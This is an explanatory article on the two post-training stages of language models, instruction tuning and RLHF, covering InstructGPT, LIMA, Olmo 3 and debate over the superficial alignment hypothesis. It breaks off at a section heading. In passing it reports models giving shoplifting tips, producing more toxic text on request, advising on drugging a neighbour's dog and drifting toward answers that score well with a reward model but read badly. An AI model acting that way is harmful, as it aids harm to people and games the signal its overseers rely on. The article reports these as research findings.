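# Instruction tuning and human or AI critique as two stages of aligning language models

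## How a text predictor becomes an assistant in two stages

Developers use two stages of training to turn a large language model, a program that predicts text, into an assistant that answers requests. Both come after pretraining, the long and expensive run in which the model learns to predict text from the internet. In the first stage, *instruction tuning*, the model learns to reproduce worked examples of requests and answers. In the second, the *critique stage*, people or other models judge the model's own answers, and further training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. Critique here means any graded judgement, whether a ranking, a score or a written comment. When people give the critique and the method is reinforcement learning, researchers call the second stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI set the pattern in early 2022 with its InstructGPT models,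 and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still describe that sequence of steps as the typical one.

### What a base model does with a question

A *base model* is a language model straight after pretraining. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

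p(s) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₖ | s₁, …, sₖ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns real text the highest probability possible. To generate new text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

This procedure treats a question like any other text. On a web page, an answer often follows a question, but if the page is an exam paper or a list of essay topics, another question may follow instead. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the post that announced InstructGPT in January 2022, includes an example from GPT-3, the company's 2020 base model. Given the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences," GPT-3 continued with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI,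 explained the behaviour in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

The list is a reasonable guess about how web text would continue, but we can infer little from it about whether GPT-3 could have explained the moon landing. When another prompt asked about a short piece of code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options in the printed example, but it answered the question in about half of its attempts. A base model may or may not answer a question, so the user has to arrange the prompt to make an answer the most likely continuation, for instance by putting a few solved examples before the question.

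### Demonstrations, preference pairs and KL divergence

Instruction tuning trains the model on text in which an answer always follows the request, which makes an answer the likely continuation. Each training example, called a *demonstration*, pairs an instruction with an answer for the model to reproduce. The person or other model that writes the answer is called the *teacher*. The model still trains by predicting the next token, but on far less text than in pretraining.

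Liu and colleagues use a prompt from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots, as their running example. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. A demonstration would supply one good answer, such as "Yes, Cyril Ramaphosa", and training would raise the probability of those words after that question. A *preference pair* has two answers and a label for the better one. Here, Flan-T5-XXL's answer was "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4's answer named Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised the user to check a recent source. The annotator chose GPT-4's answer.

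The label gives training an answer to move away from, which the demonstration lacks, but it is otherwise less informative. It doesn't show whether the preferred answer is good or only better than a bad one, or why the annotator preferred it. The annotator may have liked the correct name, the caution or just the fuller reply, and a single pair isn't enough to tell which. Pairs are still attractive because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, especially for qualities such as tone or harmlessness, where no single answer is correct.

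People cannot judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, on the pairs to give any answer a numerical score. The score only approximates what the critics would have chosen, and a model under training can drift towards high-scoring answers that read badly. Developers usually limit this drift by keeping the model close to a *reference model*, normally the instruction-tuned model that the critique stage started from.

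*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model under training has moved from the reference model. For a given prompt, it is estimated by sampling many answers from the model under training, calculating how many times more probable each answer is under this model than under the reference model, and averaging the natural logarithms of those ratios. If the two models assign the same probabilities, the result is zero. An answer that has become ten times as probable has a logarithm of about 2.3. Training subtracts a multiple of this average from the reward, so a change in behaviour is favoured only when it raises the score by more than it raises the penalty.

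### Two lines of research before 2022

Demonstrations and preference pairs come from two bodies of work that developed separately. In one, multitask training on instructions, researchers took existing datasets for tasks such as translation, question answering and sentiment classification, put a written instruction in front of each item, trained one model on the mixture, and tested it on tasks they had left out. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) review this work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. They report that training on many tasks with instructions consistently improves performance on unseen tasks, with or without solved examples in the prompt.

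The other line, learning from human preferences, began in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. A person watched two short clips of behaviour and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent then trained on the reward model's output without access to the game's own score. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, for continuing text in a given style and for summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues, followed in 2020. Labellers compared two summaries of the same text, and a reward model learned to predict their choice. The summarization model was then trained on the reward model's output, using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

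By 2020, researchers had developed the methods of the critique stage, but only for a narrow task. The multitask work covered many tasks, but they came from academic benchmarks, which tend to use questions that a program can mark. Ouyang and colleagues describe their contribution as a direct application of RLHF to a broad range of language tasks.

### How OpenAI built InstructGPT

OpenAI started from GPT-3 in three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. It used a screening test to select candidates who recognised sensitive content and whose judgements matched the researchers'.

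The prompts came mostly from customers trying out an earlier InstructGPT model in the Playground, OpenAI's web interface. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to ordinary GPT-3, so the contractors wrote the first prompts, some on tasks of their own choosing and others based on uses people had named when applying for access. The researchers limited each customer to 200 prompts, removed personal information from the training set, and made sure no customer appeared in both the training and test sets. Customers asked the model to generate text in 45.6% of their prompts, and over 96% of the data was in English.

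Ouyang and colleagues then worked in three steps:

1. For about 13,000 prompts, contractors wrote demonstrations, and GPT-3 learned to reproduce them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several model answers from best to worst, and a reward model learned to predict their choices.
3. For about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all, the model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) raised the probability of high-scoring answers, less a KL penalty.

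The first step is instruction tuning, and the second and third make up the critique stage. Liu and colleagues use "two-stage RLHF" for the second and third steps alone, the reward model and the optimisation against it. When the researchers varied the weight of the penalty in the third step, labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with a weight of 2. The best results came from weights near 0.01 and 0.02.

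For the largest model, instruction tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

OpenAI noted at the time that the versions it deployed to customers used the same human data as these models but a slightly different training method. According to OpenAI's description of one deployed version, text-davinci-002, which a commenter later passed on under *Update to mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, it was trained by supervised learning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Only its successor, text-davinci-003, went through reinforcement learning. Critique therefore helped choose text-davinci-002's training data, but the model learned by imitation. It was a mistake to treat results on that model as evidence about reinforcement learning,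 and the post corrects this mistake in its title.

### What the labellers preferred

The main test was a plain one. Labellers saw answers from different models to prompts from customers outside the training set and judged which they liked better. GPT-3 came last. GPT-3 with a helpful prefix of solved examples came next, then the instruction-tuned model, and the critique-trained model came first. Labellers preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to those of prompted GPT-3 in 71%. Against the instruction-tuned model of the same size it won 73.4%, which is the figure that bears most directly on what the second stage added. (GPT-3 models tuned on FLAN and T0, two of the academic instruction collections, did slightly worse than the instruction-tuned model.)

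Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The comparison measured which answers people liked on prompts from OpenAI's customers, so it does not show that the small model knew as much as the large one.

Ouyang and colleagues tested two objections to this comparison. Customers had written the prompts for an instruction-following model, which puts GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly. The contractors who judged the answers had also produced the training data, so OpenAI hired a separate group who had not. The new group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

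OpenAI concluded that training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it took so little compute. The prompted baseline gives this some support. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the best one reduced InstructGPT's win rate over GPT-3 from 85% to 71% without any training. That still left a large gap, though, and using little compute does not by itself prove that a model has learned nothing new.

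### Losses on benchmarks and their repair

Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in the critique stage also lowered their models' scores on several public language benchmarks. They call this an "alignment tax", a loss of ability that comes with better behaviour and gives developers a reason to skip the training. To counter this, they mixed pretraining into the third step. Alongside each update from the reward model, the model also trained on ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, with eight such examples for every answer it wrote. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained with this mixture.

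The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. "Few-shot" means that the prompt contained solved examples, and "zero-shot" that it did not.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned | Critique-trained, no mixing | InstructGPT (with mixing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
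| DROP, reading with arithmetic, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, common sense, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Mixing pretraining text into the critique stage fully restores performance on SQuADv2 with examples and recovers most of the loss on translation. On HellaSwag, InstructGPT ends up scoring above GPT-3. On DROP without examples, the mixing recovers almost nothing. The score there had already fallen from 27.5 to 15.8 in the instruction-tuned model, so reinforcement learning did not cause all of the loss.

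In tests on the smallest model, a stronger KL penalty, which holds the model closer to its starting point, did not fully restore the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, even at a hundred times the usual weight and with GPT-3 itself as the reference. It also sharply reduced the reward. Mixing in pretraining data roughly doubled the training time, but labellers liked the resulting models about as well as before.

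The table's columns compare finished models, so the difference between two neighbouring columns is not exactly the effect of one stage. The instruction-tuned model trained on the demonstrations for 16 passes, whereas the models that went on to reinforcement learning first trained on them for 2 passes, with some pretraining text mixed in.

### Invented facts: the instruction-tuned model did better

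Ouyang and colleagues report that InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% vs. 41%) on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising an article, where the answer should use only information from the input. The comparison is accurate, but it omits the intermediate model, which had been through only the first stage, instruction tuning.

OpenAI gave the missing number in its announcement, with the model sizes combined. GPT-3 invented facts in 41.4% of cases, the model with only instruction tuning in 7.8%, and InstructGPT, the final model, in 17.2%. On this measure, all of the improvement came from the first stage, and the final model invented facts more than twice as often as the model that had only imitated demonstrations. The paper gives 21% for InstructGPT instead of 17.2%, and neither document explains the difference, but the models rank in the same order with either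 figure.

Ouyang and colleagues do not test why the preferred model invents more, but their data suggest an explanation. The contractors' demonstrations were short, with a median of 18 tokens for prompts they had written themselves, and a model that imitates short answers has fewer chances to invent anything. Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fit this explanation. The largest instruction-tuned model gave true answers 51.5% of the time, but answers that were both true and informative only 27.1% of the time. For InstructGPT, the figures were 71.2% and 68.9%. These scores come from an automatic grader that, as the researchers acknowledge, overstated the gains from reinforcement learning. Human ratings showed a smaller improvement, and the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. Still, the gap between the instruction-tuned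 model's two scores suggests that it avoids errors partly by saying little.

The instructions to the critics may also have contributed. Contractors labelling the training data were told to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness, so the reward model could have learned to prefer a fuller answer with one invented detail to a thin but correct one. This is conjecture, but the numbers do justify counting invented facts separately from preferences when evaluating such training, since the second stage was a clear success by the preference measure alone. They also justify comparing the final model with the instruction-tuned model as well as the base model.

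### What "aligned" meant, and to whom

OpenAI presented InstructGPT as a step in aligning language models, using a definition from Amanda Askell and colleagues (2021): a model is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers needed a measurable stand-in for each quality. They judged helpfulness by which answers labellers preferred. Measuring honesty would have meant comparing what a model states with what it "believes", which nobody could observe, so they measured truthfulness instead, using the rate of invented facts and the TruthfulQA benchmark. For harm, they first asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how the answer would be used. They then asked narrower questions, such as whether an answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

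Labellers were also told to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. InstructGPT's behaviour reflects the training priority. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it offered tips. When told to complete sentences in the most biased and offensive way, the largest InstructGPT scored 0.40 on an automatic measure of toxicity, against 0.29 for GPT-3, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

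Ouyang and colleagues describe their model as aligned to the stated preferences of a particular group, and expressly not to "human values" in any broader sense. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, ahead of Americans at 17%. The contractors agreed with one another on roughly 73% of comparisons, and OpenAI collected only one opinion on most comparisons. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Customers also influenced the training through the prompts they sent, and they had come off a waiting list that began with OpenAI's own employees.

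## Choosing examples and training on them

Instruction tuning uses the same loss function as pretraining, so a developer's main decisions are which requests to include, who answers them, how many examples to collect and how many times to train on them.

### Preparing the demonstrations

Developers start by choosing prompts. The *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, recommends prompts that resemble what people will ask the finished model. Developers can collect real requests, as OpenAI did from its customers, and write or generate others to fill gaps. OpenAI also removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening, and asked its contractors to skip any prompt whose purpose they couldn't work out.

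Each prompt then needs an answer. The model will learn to reproduce that answer, including its mistakes, so careful developers check answers before training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes these checks in detail. The family has a Think version, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. For many programming prompts in the Think data, the developers had another company's model, QwQ-32B, write up to 16 answers per prompt, and kept those that passed automatic tests. When a prompt set precise constraints, they kept an answer only if a program confirmed that it met them. They also dropped answers that broke off mid-reasoning, repeated themselves or mentioned other AI developers, and reduced the number of requests that a text model can't fulfill, such as requests for pictures.

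They also removed training examples that overlapped with the tests they planned to use. An example counted as overlapping if it contained at least half of the eight-token sequences in a test item. Otherwise, a good test score might only reflect memorization.

### Chat format and masking

A *chat template* turns each conversation into one string of tokens. Special markers show where each message begins and ends and whether it comes from the system, the user or the assistant. The system message gives standing information or instructions, such as today's date or a tone to adopt. When someone uses the finished model, the software ends the prompt with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues until it produces the marker that closes it. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe adding a new end-of-turn marker to Meta's LLaMa base model because the existing end-of-text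 marker might carry other meanings from pretraining.

The model reads the whole string, but the loss counts only the assistant's tokens. This is called *masking* the prompt, and it trains the model to answer requests rather than to predict them. In a conversation with several turns, the developer can include every assistant reply in the loss or only the last one. Including only the last is safer if the earlier ones are weak, because the model then reads them as context without learning to imitate them.

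### The loss for a two-token answer

For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the loss is the *negative log-likelihood* of the answer:

L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the demonstrated answer has two tokens, "Paris" and the end-of-turn marker. Before training, the model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "Paris" and 0.5 to the marker after "Paris". The loss is −ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −ln 0.1 = 2.303. Training raises the two probabilities to 0.8 and 0.9, and the loss falls to −ln 0.72 = 0.329. The chance that the model gives exactly this answer rises from 10% to 72%, partly because the model has learned to stop after answering.

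The loss depends only on the probabilities of the demonstrated tokens. After training, all the other first tokens share the remaining 0.2. If most of that goes to "The", the model will sometimes write "The capital is Paris", which is fine. If most of it goes to "Lyon", the model will sometimes be wrong. The loss is 0.329 in both cases.

Training updates also don't account for how harmful a wrong token is. A model gives every possible token a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. For any token other than the demonstrated one, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score equals the token's current probability. An update therefore pushes down the score of a harmless alternative with a probability of 0.3 three times as hard as that of a dangerous one with a probability of 0.1. Demonstrations can't mark one wrong answer as worse than another, which is one reason to add a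 critique stage.

Developers make these updates smaller than those in pretraining. RLHF Book gives a typical learning rate (the size of each step) as 10 to 100 times lower. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, the peak rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning. Olmo 3's developers used a higher rate for instruction tuning, 5 to 8 × 10⁻⁵, partly because they packed several examples into each training sequence, so each update averaged over more text.

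In an exercise that accompanies the chapter, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the role markers. After a few hundred training updates, it answers briefly and stops. If the learning rate is too high, the answers keep the right format but their content gets worse.

### Why InstructGPT trained for 16 passes

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on demonstrations for 16 *epochs*, or passes over the data, even though the loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after one. A rise in this loss is the usual sign of overfitting and the textbook signal to stop, but extra passes kept improving both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The team then chose the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) by its reward-model score on held-out prompts.

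They don't explain why the two measures disagreed, but the formula for the loss suggests a reason. Held-out loss depends on the probability the model assigns to one contractor's exact words. With each pass, the model probably favors particular phrasings more strongly, which raises the loss sharply whenever the contractor chose another. If the probability of the contractor's opening word falls from 0.2 to 0.02, the loss on that word rises by 2.3, even if the model's answer would be just as good as before.

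Zhou and colleagues also found that perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, didn't track the quality of their model's answers, so they trained for 15 passes and picked a checkpoint from between the fifth and tenth passes by reading answers to 50 held-out prompts. Olmo 3's developers made only two passes, to avoid overfitting. They tried several learning rates, compared the resulting models on a suite of benchmarks, and tested the best ones with a set of informal questions, which they call a "vibe test", without relying on held-out loss. The final Think checkpoint from this stage is a weighted average of two models trained at different learning rates.

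The difference in the number of passes partly reflects the size of the datasets. Sixteen passes over InstructGPT's roughly 13,000 demonstrations come to about 208,000 examples, counting repeats, whereas two passes over the Olmo 3 Instruct data come to 4.3 million. A small dataset needs repetition to change the model much.

OpenAI trained the reward model on contractors' rankings, then used it to choose the instruction-tuned checkpoint. InstructGPT therefore won 73.4% of comparisons against a model that had already benefited from some critique.

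### Public tasks, human writers and model writers

The cheapest way to get example answers is to reuse existing ones, as in FLAN and T0, the 2021 collections of public datasets rewritten as instructions. OpenAI tested how well such data prepares a model for ordinary requests by tuning the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time.

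Those two figures mix the effect of the examples with the effect of the critique stage, which only InstructGPT had been through. For a cleaner comparison, Ouyang and colleagues also tested the FLAN and T0 versions against GPT-3 tuned only on the contractors' demonstrations. The FLAN version won 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%, a wider gap than their phrase "slightly worse" suggests. The model tuned on about 13,000 purpose-written answers therefore did better than those tuned on a million converted ones.

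They give two reasons. The first is that public datasets consist mostly of tasks that a program can mark, chiefly classification and question answering. These tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The second is that it is hard for public datasets to match the variety of real users' requests. Both reasons concern how well the training data match actual use, and the test favoured the contractors' data in this respect because the test prompts came from the same customer base. Ouyang and colleagues thought that the broadest model would be trained on both kinds of data.

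Later developers did combine them. *Olmo 3* includes an experiment that shows what each kind contributes. The developers tuned an OLMo 2 model on a base mixture of 100,000 examples, then repeated the training with one category of data added. The scores for some of the additions were:

| Data added to the base mixture | BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | MATH | Coding | AlpacaEval (chat) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
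|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 6.6 | 23.2 | 5.8 | 61.7 |
| FLAN | 35.0 | 6.6 | 21.3 | 5.8 | 60.3 |
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 30.7 | 6.9 | 23.2 | 19.2 | 59.7 |
| Precise instructions | 24.7 | 7.9 | 14.6 | 5.5 | 74.1 |
| Mathematics | 23.9 | 14.0 | 18.3 | 5.4 | 54.0 |

FLAN raised the reasoning score but did not change the chat score. Prompts from real conversations more than tripled it. Extra data for one skill can also weaken another. The precise-instruction examples lowered the coding score by more than a third, and the mathematics examples lowered the score for following instructions. These differences are large, though smaller ones in the table may be noise. The final Instruct mixture has 89,981 FLAN prompts, about 4% of the total.

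Human writers can produce an answer to any request, in whatever style the developer wants, but they are slow and expensive. Soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, human-written sets with as few as 10,000 examples, such as No Robots, gave the best results among open models. According to RLHF Book, large sets of model-written answers now work better on most tasks.

Self-Instruct, which Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in 2022, popularised model-written data. The method starts with a small set of human-written tasks. A language model is given a few of them, writes similar new instructions and then answers them, and a filter removes near-copies and faulty items. Stanford's Alpaca team used this approach in 2023 to produce 52,000 examples for tuning Meta's LLaMA.

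In current training sets, developers often keep human prompts and have a strong model write the answers. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 wrote most of the reasoning and answers for Olmo 3 Think. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the developers kept older prompts and replaced the answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with answers by GPT-4.1. But the trained model picks up the stronger model's habits as well as its skill. Olmo 3's developers had to filter out reasoning with too many Chinese characters, and for the larger model they removed answers in which the assistant claimed to be another company's product. They also added 290 prompts about Olmo's own identity to the Think data.

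### How far 1,000 examples go

LIMA tested how few demonstrations a strong base model needs. Zhou and colleagues tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from an academic collection, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted the requests to vary and the answers to share one style. Stack Exchange answers had to score at least 10, be 1,200 to 4,096 characters long, and avoid the first person and references to other answers.

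Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of five other models. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of cases against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. They preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. LIMA also did better than a LLaMa of the same size tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. In a separate check of 50 LIMA answers, the researchers rated half excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked.

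To find out why so little data was enough, Zhou and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMa on different sets of examples and had ChatGPT grade the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by about half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions also gave better results than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something, though the researchers concede that the two websites may differ in more than variety. Using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no difference. That result covers only forum answers graded for helpfulness, and the experiment didn't test whether more maths examples would improve a model's maths.

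LIMA's weaknesses were mostly in areas that its 1,000 training examples barely covered. The examples included no conversations, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in dialogue. After 30 conversations were added to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46 turns. Only 13 of the examples showed the assistant fully or partly refusing a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user said they planned to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended an antihistamine and explained which form was easiest to measure.

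Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) report a harsher test in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They applied the LIMA approach to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and compared the result with Meta's chat version, which had far more training. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 3.7% to 5.8%, against 23.0% for Meta's version. On a set of harmful requests, the average harm score worsened from 3.84 to 4.63, while Meta's version scored 1.00. A model that learns to be helpful from examples with hardly any refusals also becomes more helpful with harmful requests.

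Meta stopped collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 at about 27,500. Open developers have since used far more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists 939,104 prompts for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models and 866,138 for the 1- and 32-billion ones. By the end of that year, Olmo 3 Instruct had 2,152,112 prompts, including 310,572 reasoning problems with checkable answers, 227,579 examples of tool use and 186,345 programming tasks. The Olmo 3 Think data is similar in size, with about 2.27 million examples for the 7-billion-parameter model, though some prompts appear several times with different answers. *RLHF Book* suggests that around a million prompts are enough for a model that will be trained further, and that returns diminish quickly after that.

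Much of this growth has gone into teaching skills, which LIMA's forum answers were not meant to do. Skills can also carry over from one kind of demonstration to another. Olmo 3's developers found that a trial Instruct model did better if they first tuned it on the Think demonstrations, which include long written reasoning. This raised its average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8 and kept its answers about as short.

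### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues concluded from LIMA that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. They called this the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. If it is correct, a small set of good examples should be enough for alignment training.

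Developers can also use a technique called LoRA to adapt a model by training a small add-on with less than 1% as many parameters as the model. A carefully written prompt can even get a base model to follow instructions without any training. In both cases, a small change brings out abilities that the model must mostly have had already.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra et al., 2024) reports that accuracy P on a task rises with the number of fine-tuning examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), for every model and task tried. If b were 10, for instance, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.26. This gain is slow but steady, which counts against the hypothesis because a model that only needed to learn a format should stop improving early.

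In the 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert calls the hypothesis wrong but accepts the observation behind it, that a few thousand examples change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval. He thinks these gains often fail to carry over to harder tasks. He points to base models that learn to write long chains of reasoning through reinforcement learning on maths problems, and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. His own view is fairly close to the hypothesis: later training *elicits* what a base model has in it. He thinks even this probably holds only for light training, and not for the leading models, whose developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning.

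The two sides disagree partly about what terms mean. Zhou and colleagues did not define "knowledge", "capabilities" or "subdistribution of formats". If a model can solve maths problems but needs 100,000 examples before it does so reliably, it isn't clear whether that supports or contradicts the hypothesis.

### Two ways to define "superficial"

Chen and colleagues call a change to a language model superficial if adjusting the final layer can reproduce it, since the model does all its analysis of the text in earlier layers. Those layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, which the final layer converts into a score for each possible next token. The researchers froze the rest of a Llama 2 base model and trained only the final layer to match the token probabilities of Meta's chat version.

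This adjustment reproduced all of the chat version's improvement on the toxicity and safety tests. Averaged over two model sizes, it reproduced 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of the improvement in maths. For example, when asked for the total cost of some pastries, the adjusted model set out its steps neatly, as the chat version does, but added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694. The chat version had been through both stages of training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from instruction tuning.

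Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the term by how much information it takes to adapt the model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the *task complexity* as the length of the shortest program that reaches the target with the model's help:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

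A program that solved school maths problems without a language model would presumably have to be very long. With a pretrained model, it might need only a short prompt, a few compressed training examples or a small add-on. The hypothesis then becomes that many useful tasks have high complexity on their own but low complexity given a pretrained model. LIMA's small dataset, LoRA's small add-on and the carefully written prompt are all ways of writing a short program, and researchers can compare their lengths in bits.

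No procedure is guaranteed to find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Each length is therefore an upper limit on the true complexity. They tested Olmo 3 at two sizes and SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the unadapted models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo 3 from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. Following precise instructions required longer programs, and the best scores needed a little over 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes.

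Higher scores required far more information. The large Olmo 3 needed about 151 kilobytes to get from 72.2% to 78.4% on GSM8K, nearly 280 times as much information for six more points, and even much longer programs improved little on that. This largely reconciles the hypothesis with Raghavendra and colleagues' steady gains, because a model can reach a modest score with little data but need a great deal more for each further point. The base version of SmolLM3 fits the hypothesis less well, because its GSM8K score levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per parameter.

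Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried Chen and colleagues' method of training only the final layer. On the smaller Olmo 3, it produced longer programs and lower scores than the alternatives. The maths that the final layer failed to reproduce may therefore still need only a short program if it is added elsewhere in the model.

They then repeated the measurements on models that had completed all later training. The base version of the smaller Olmo 3 needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score and 25 million to reach its best score for following instructions. For the finished version, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made almost no difference. This suggests that pretraining makes a good score possible and later training shortens the program needed to reach it. However, the developers of both models had included training data for these two tests in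 the later training, which may explain part of the effect.

The definition sets no limit on how long a program may be, or how low its score, before the adaptation stops being superficial, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose one. They also could not measure how complex the tasks are without a pretrained model, so the other half of the hypothesis, that these tasks are hard to begin with, remains a reasonable assumption.

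## Collecting graded critique from people

A reward model can learn only what people record about the answers they read. Before collecting critique, a developer therefore has to decide which answers labellers will see, which qualities they should value, and whether they will choose between answers, rank them, score them or comment on them.

### Setting up the labelling task

The answers people grade should resemble those the model will produce later in training, because the reward model will have to score those too. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues sampled most of the answers from instruction-tuned models and some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. Developers can repeat the cycle by sampling from the improved model, collecting new critique and training a new reward model.

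The instructions to labellers explained helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness through examples. A helpful answer doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a truthful answer rejects the premise instead of replying that the reasons are unclear. The guidelines for the final evaluation put truthfulness and harmlessness first, but labellers could favour a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

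The wording of labelling instructions can affect the finished model. Labellers were instructed to reward humility about what can be known, and the researchers suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedges too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved.

Each labeller first gave every answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. On a second screen, the labeller ranked all the answers to the prompt, with ties encouraged. The reward model was trained on the rankings.

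Labellers could take doubtful cases to the researchers, but Ouyang and colleagues had only one person label most comparisons, to save money. If two labellers had different tastes, their conflicting judgements on similar prompts went into the training data unresolved. The researchers acknowledge that repeated labels would have helped them find the prompts on which people disagree, where one model is unlikely to suit everyone.

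### Pairs, rankings, scores and comments

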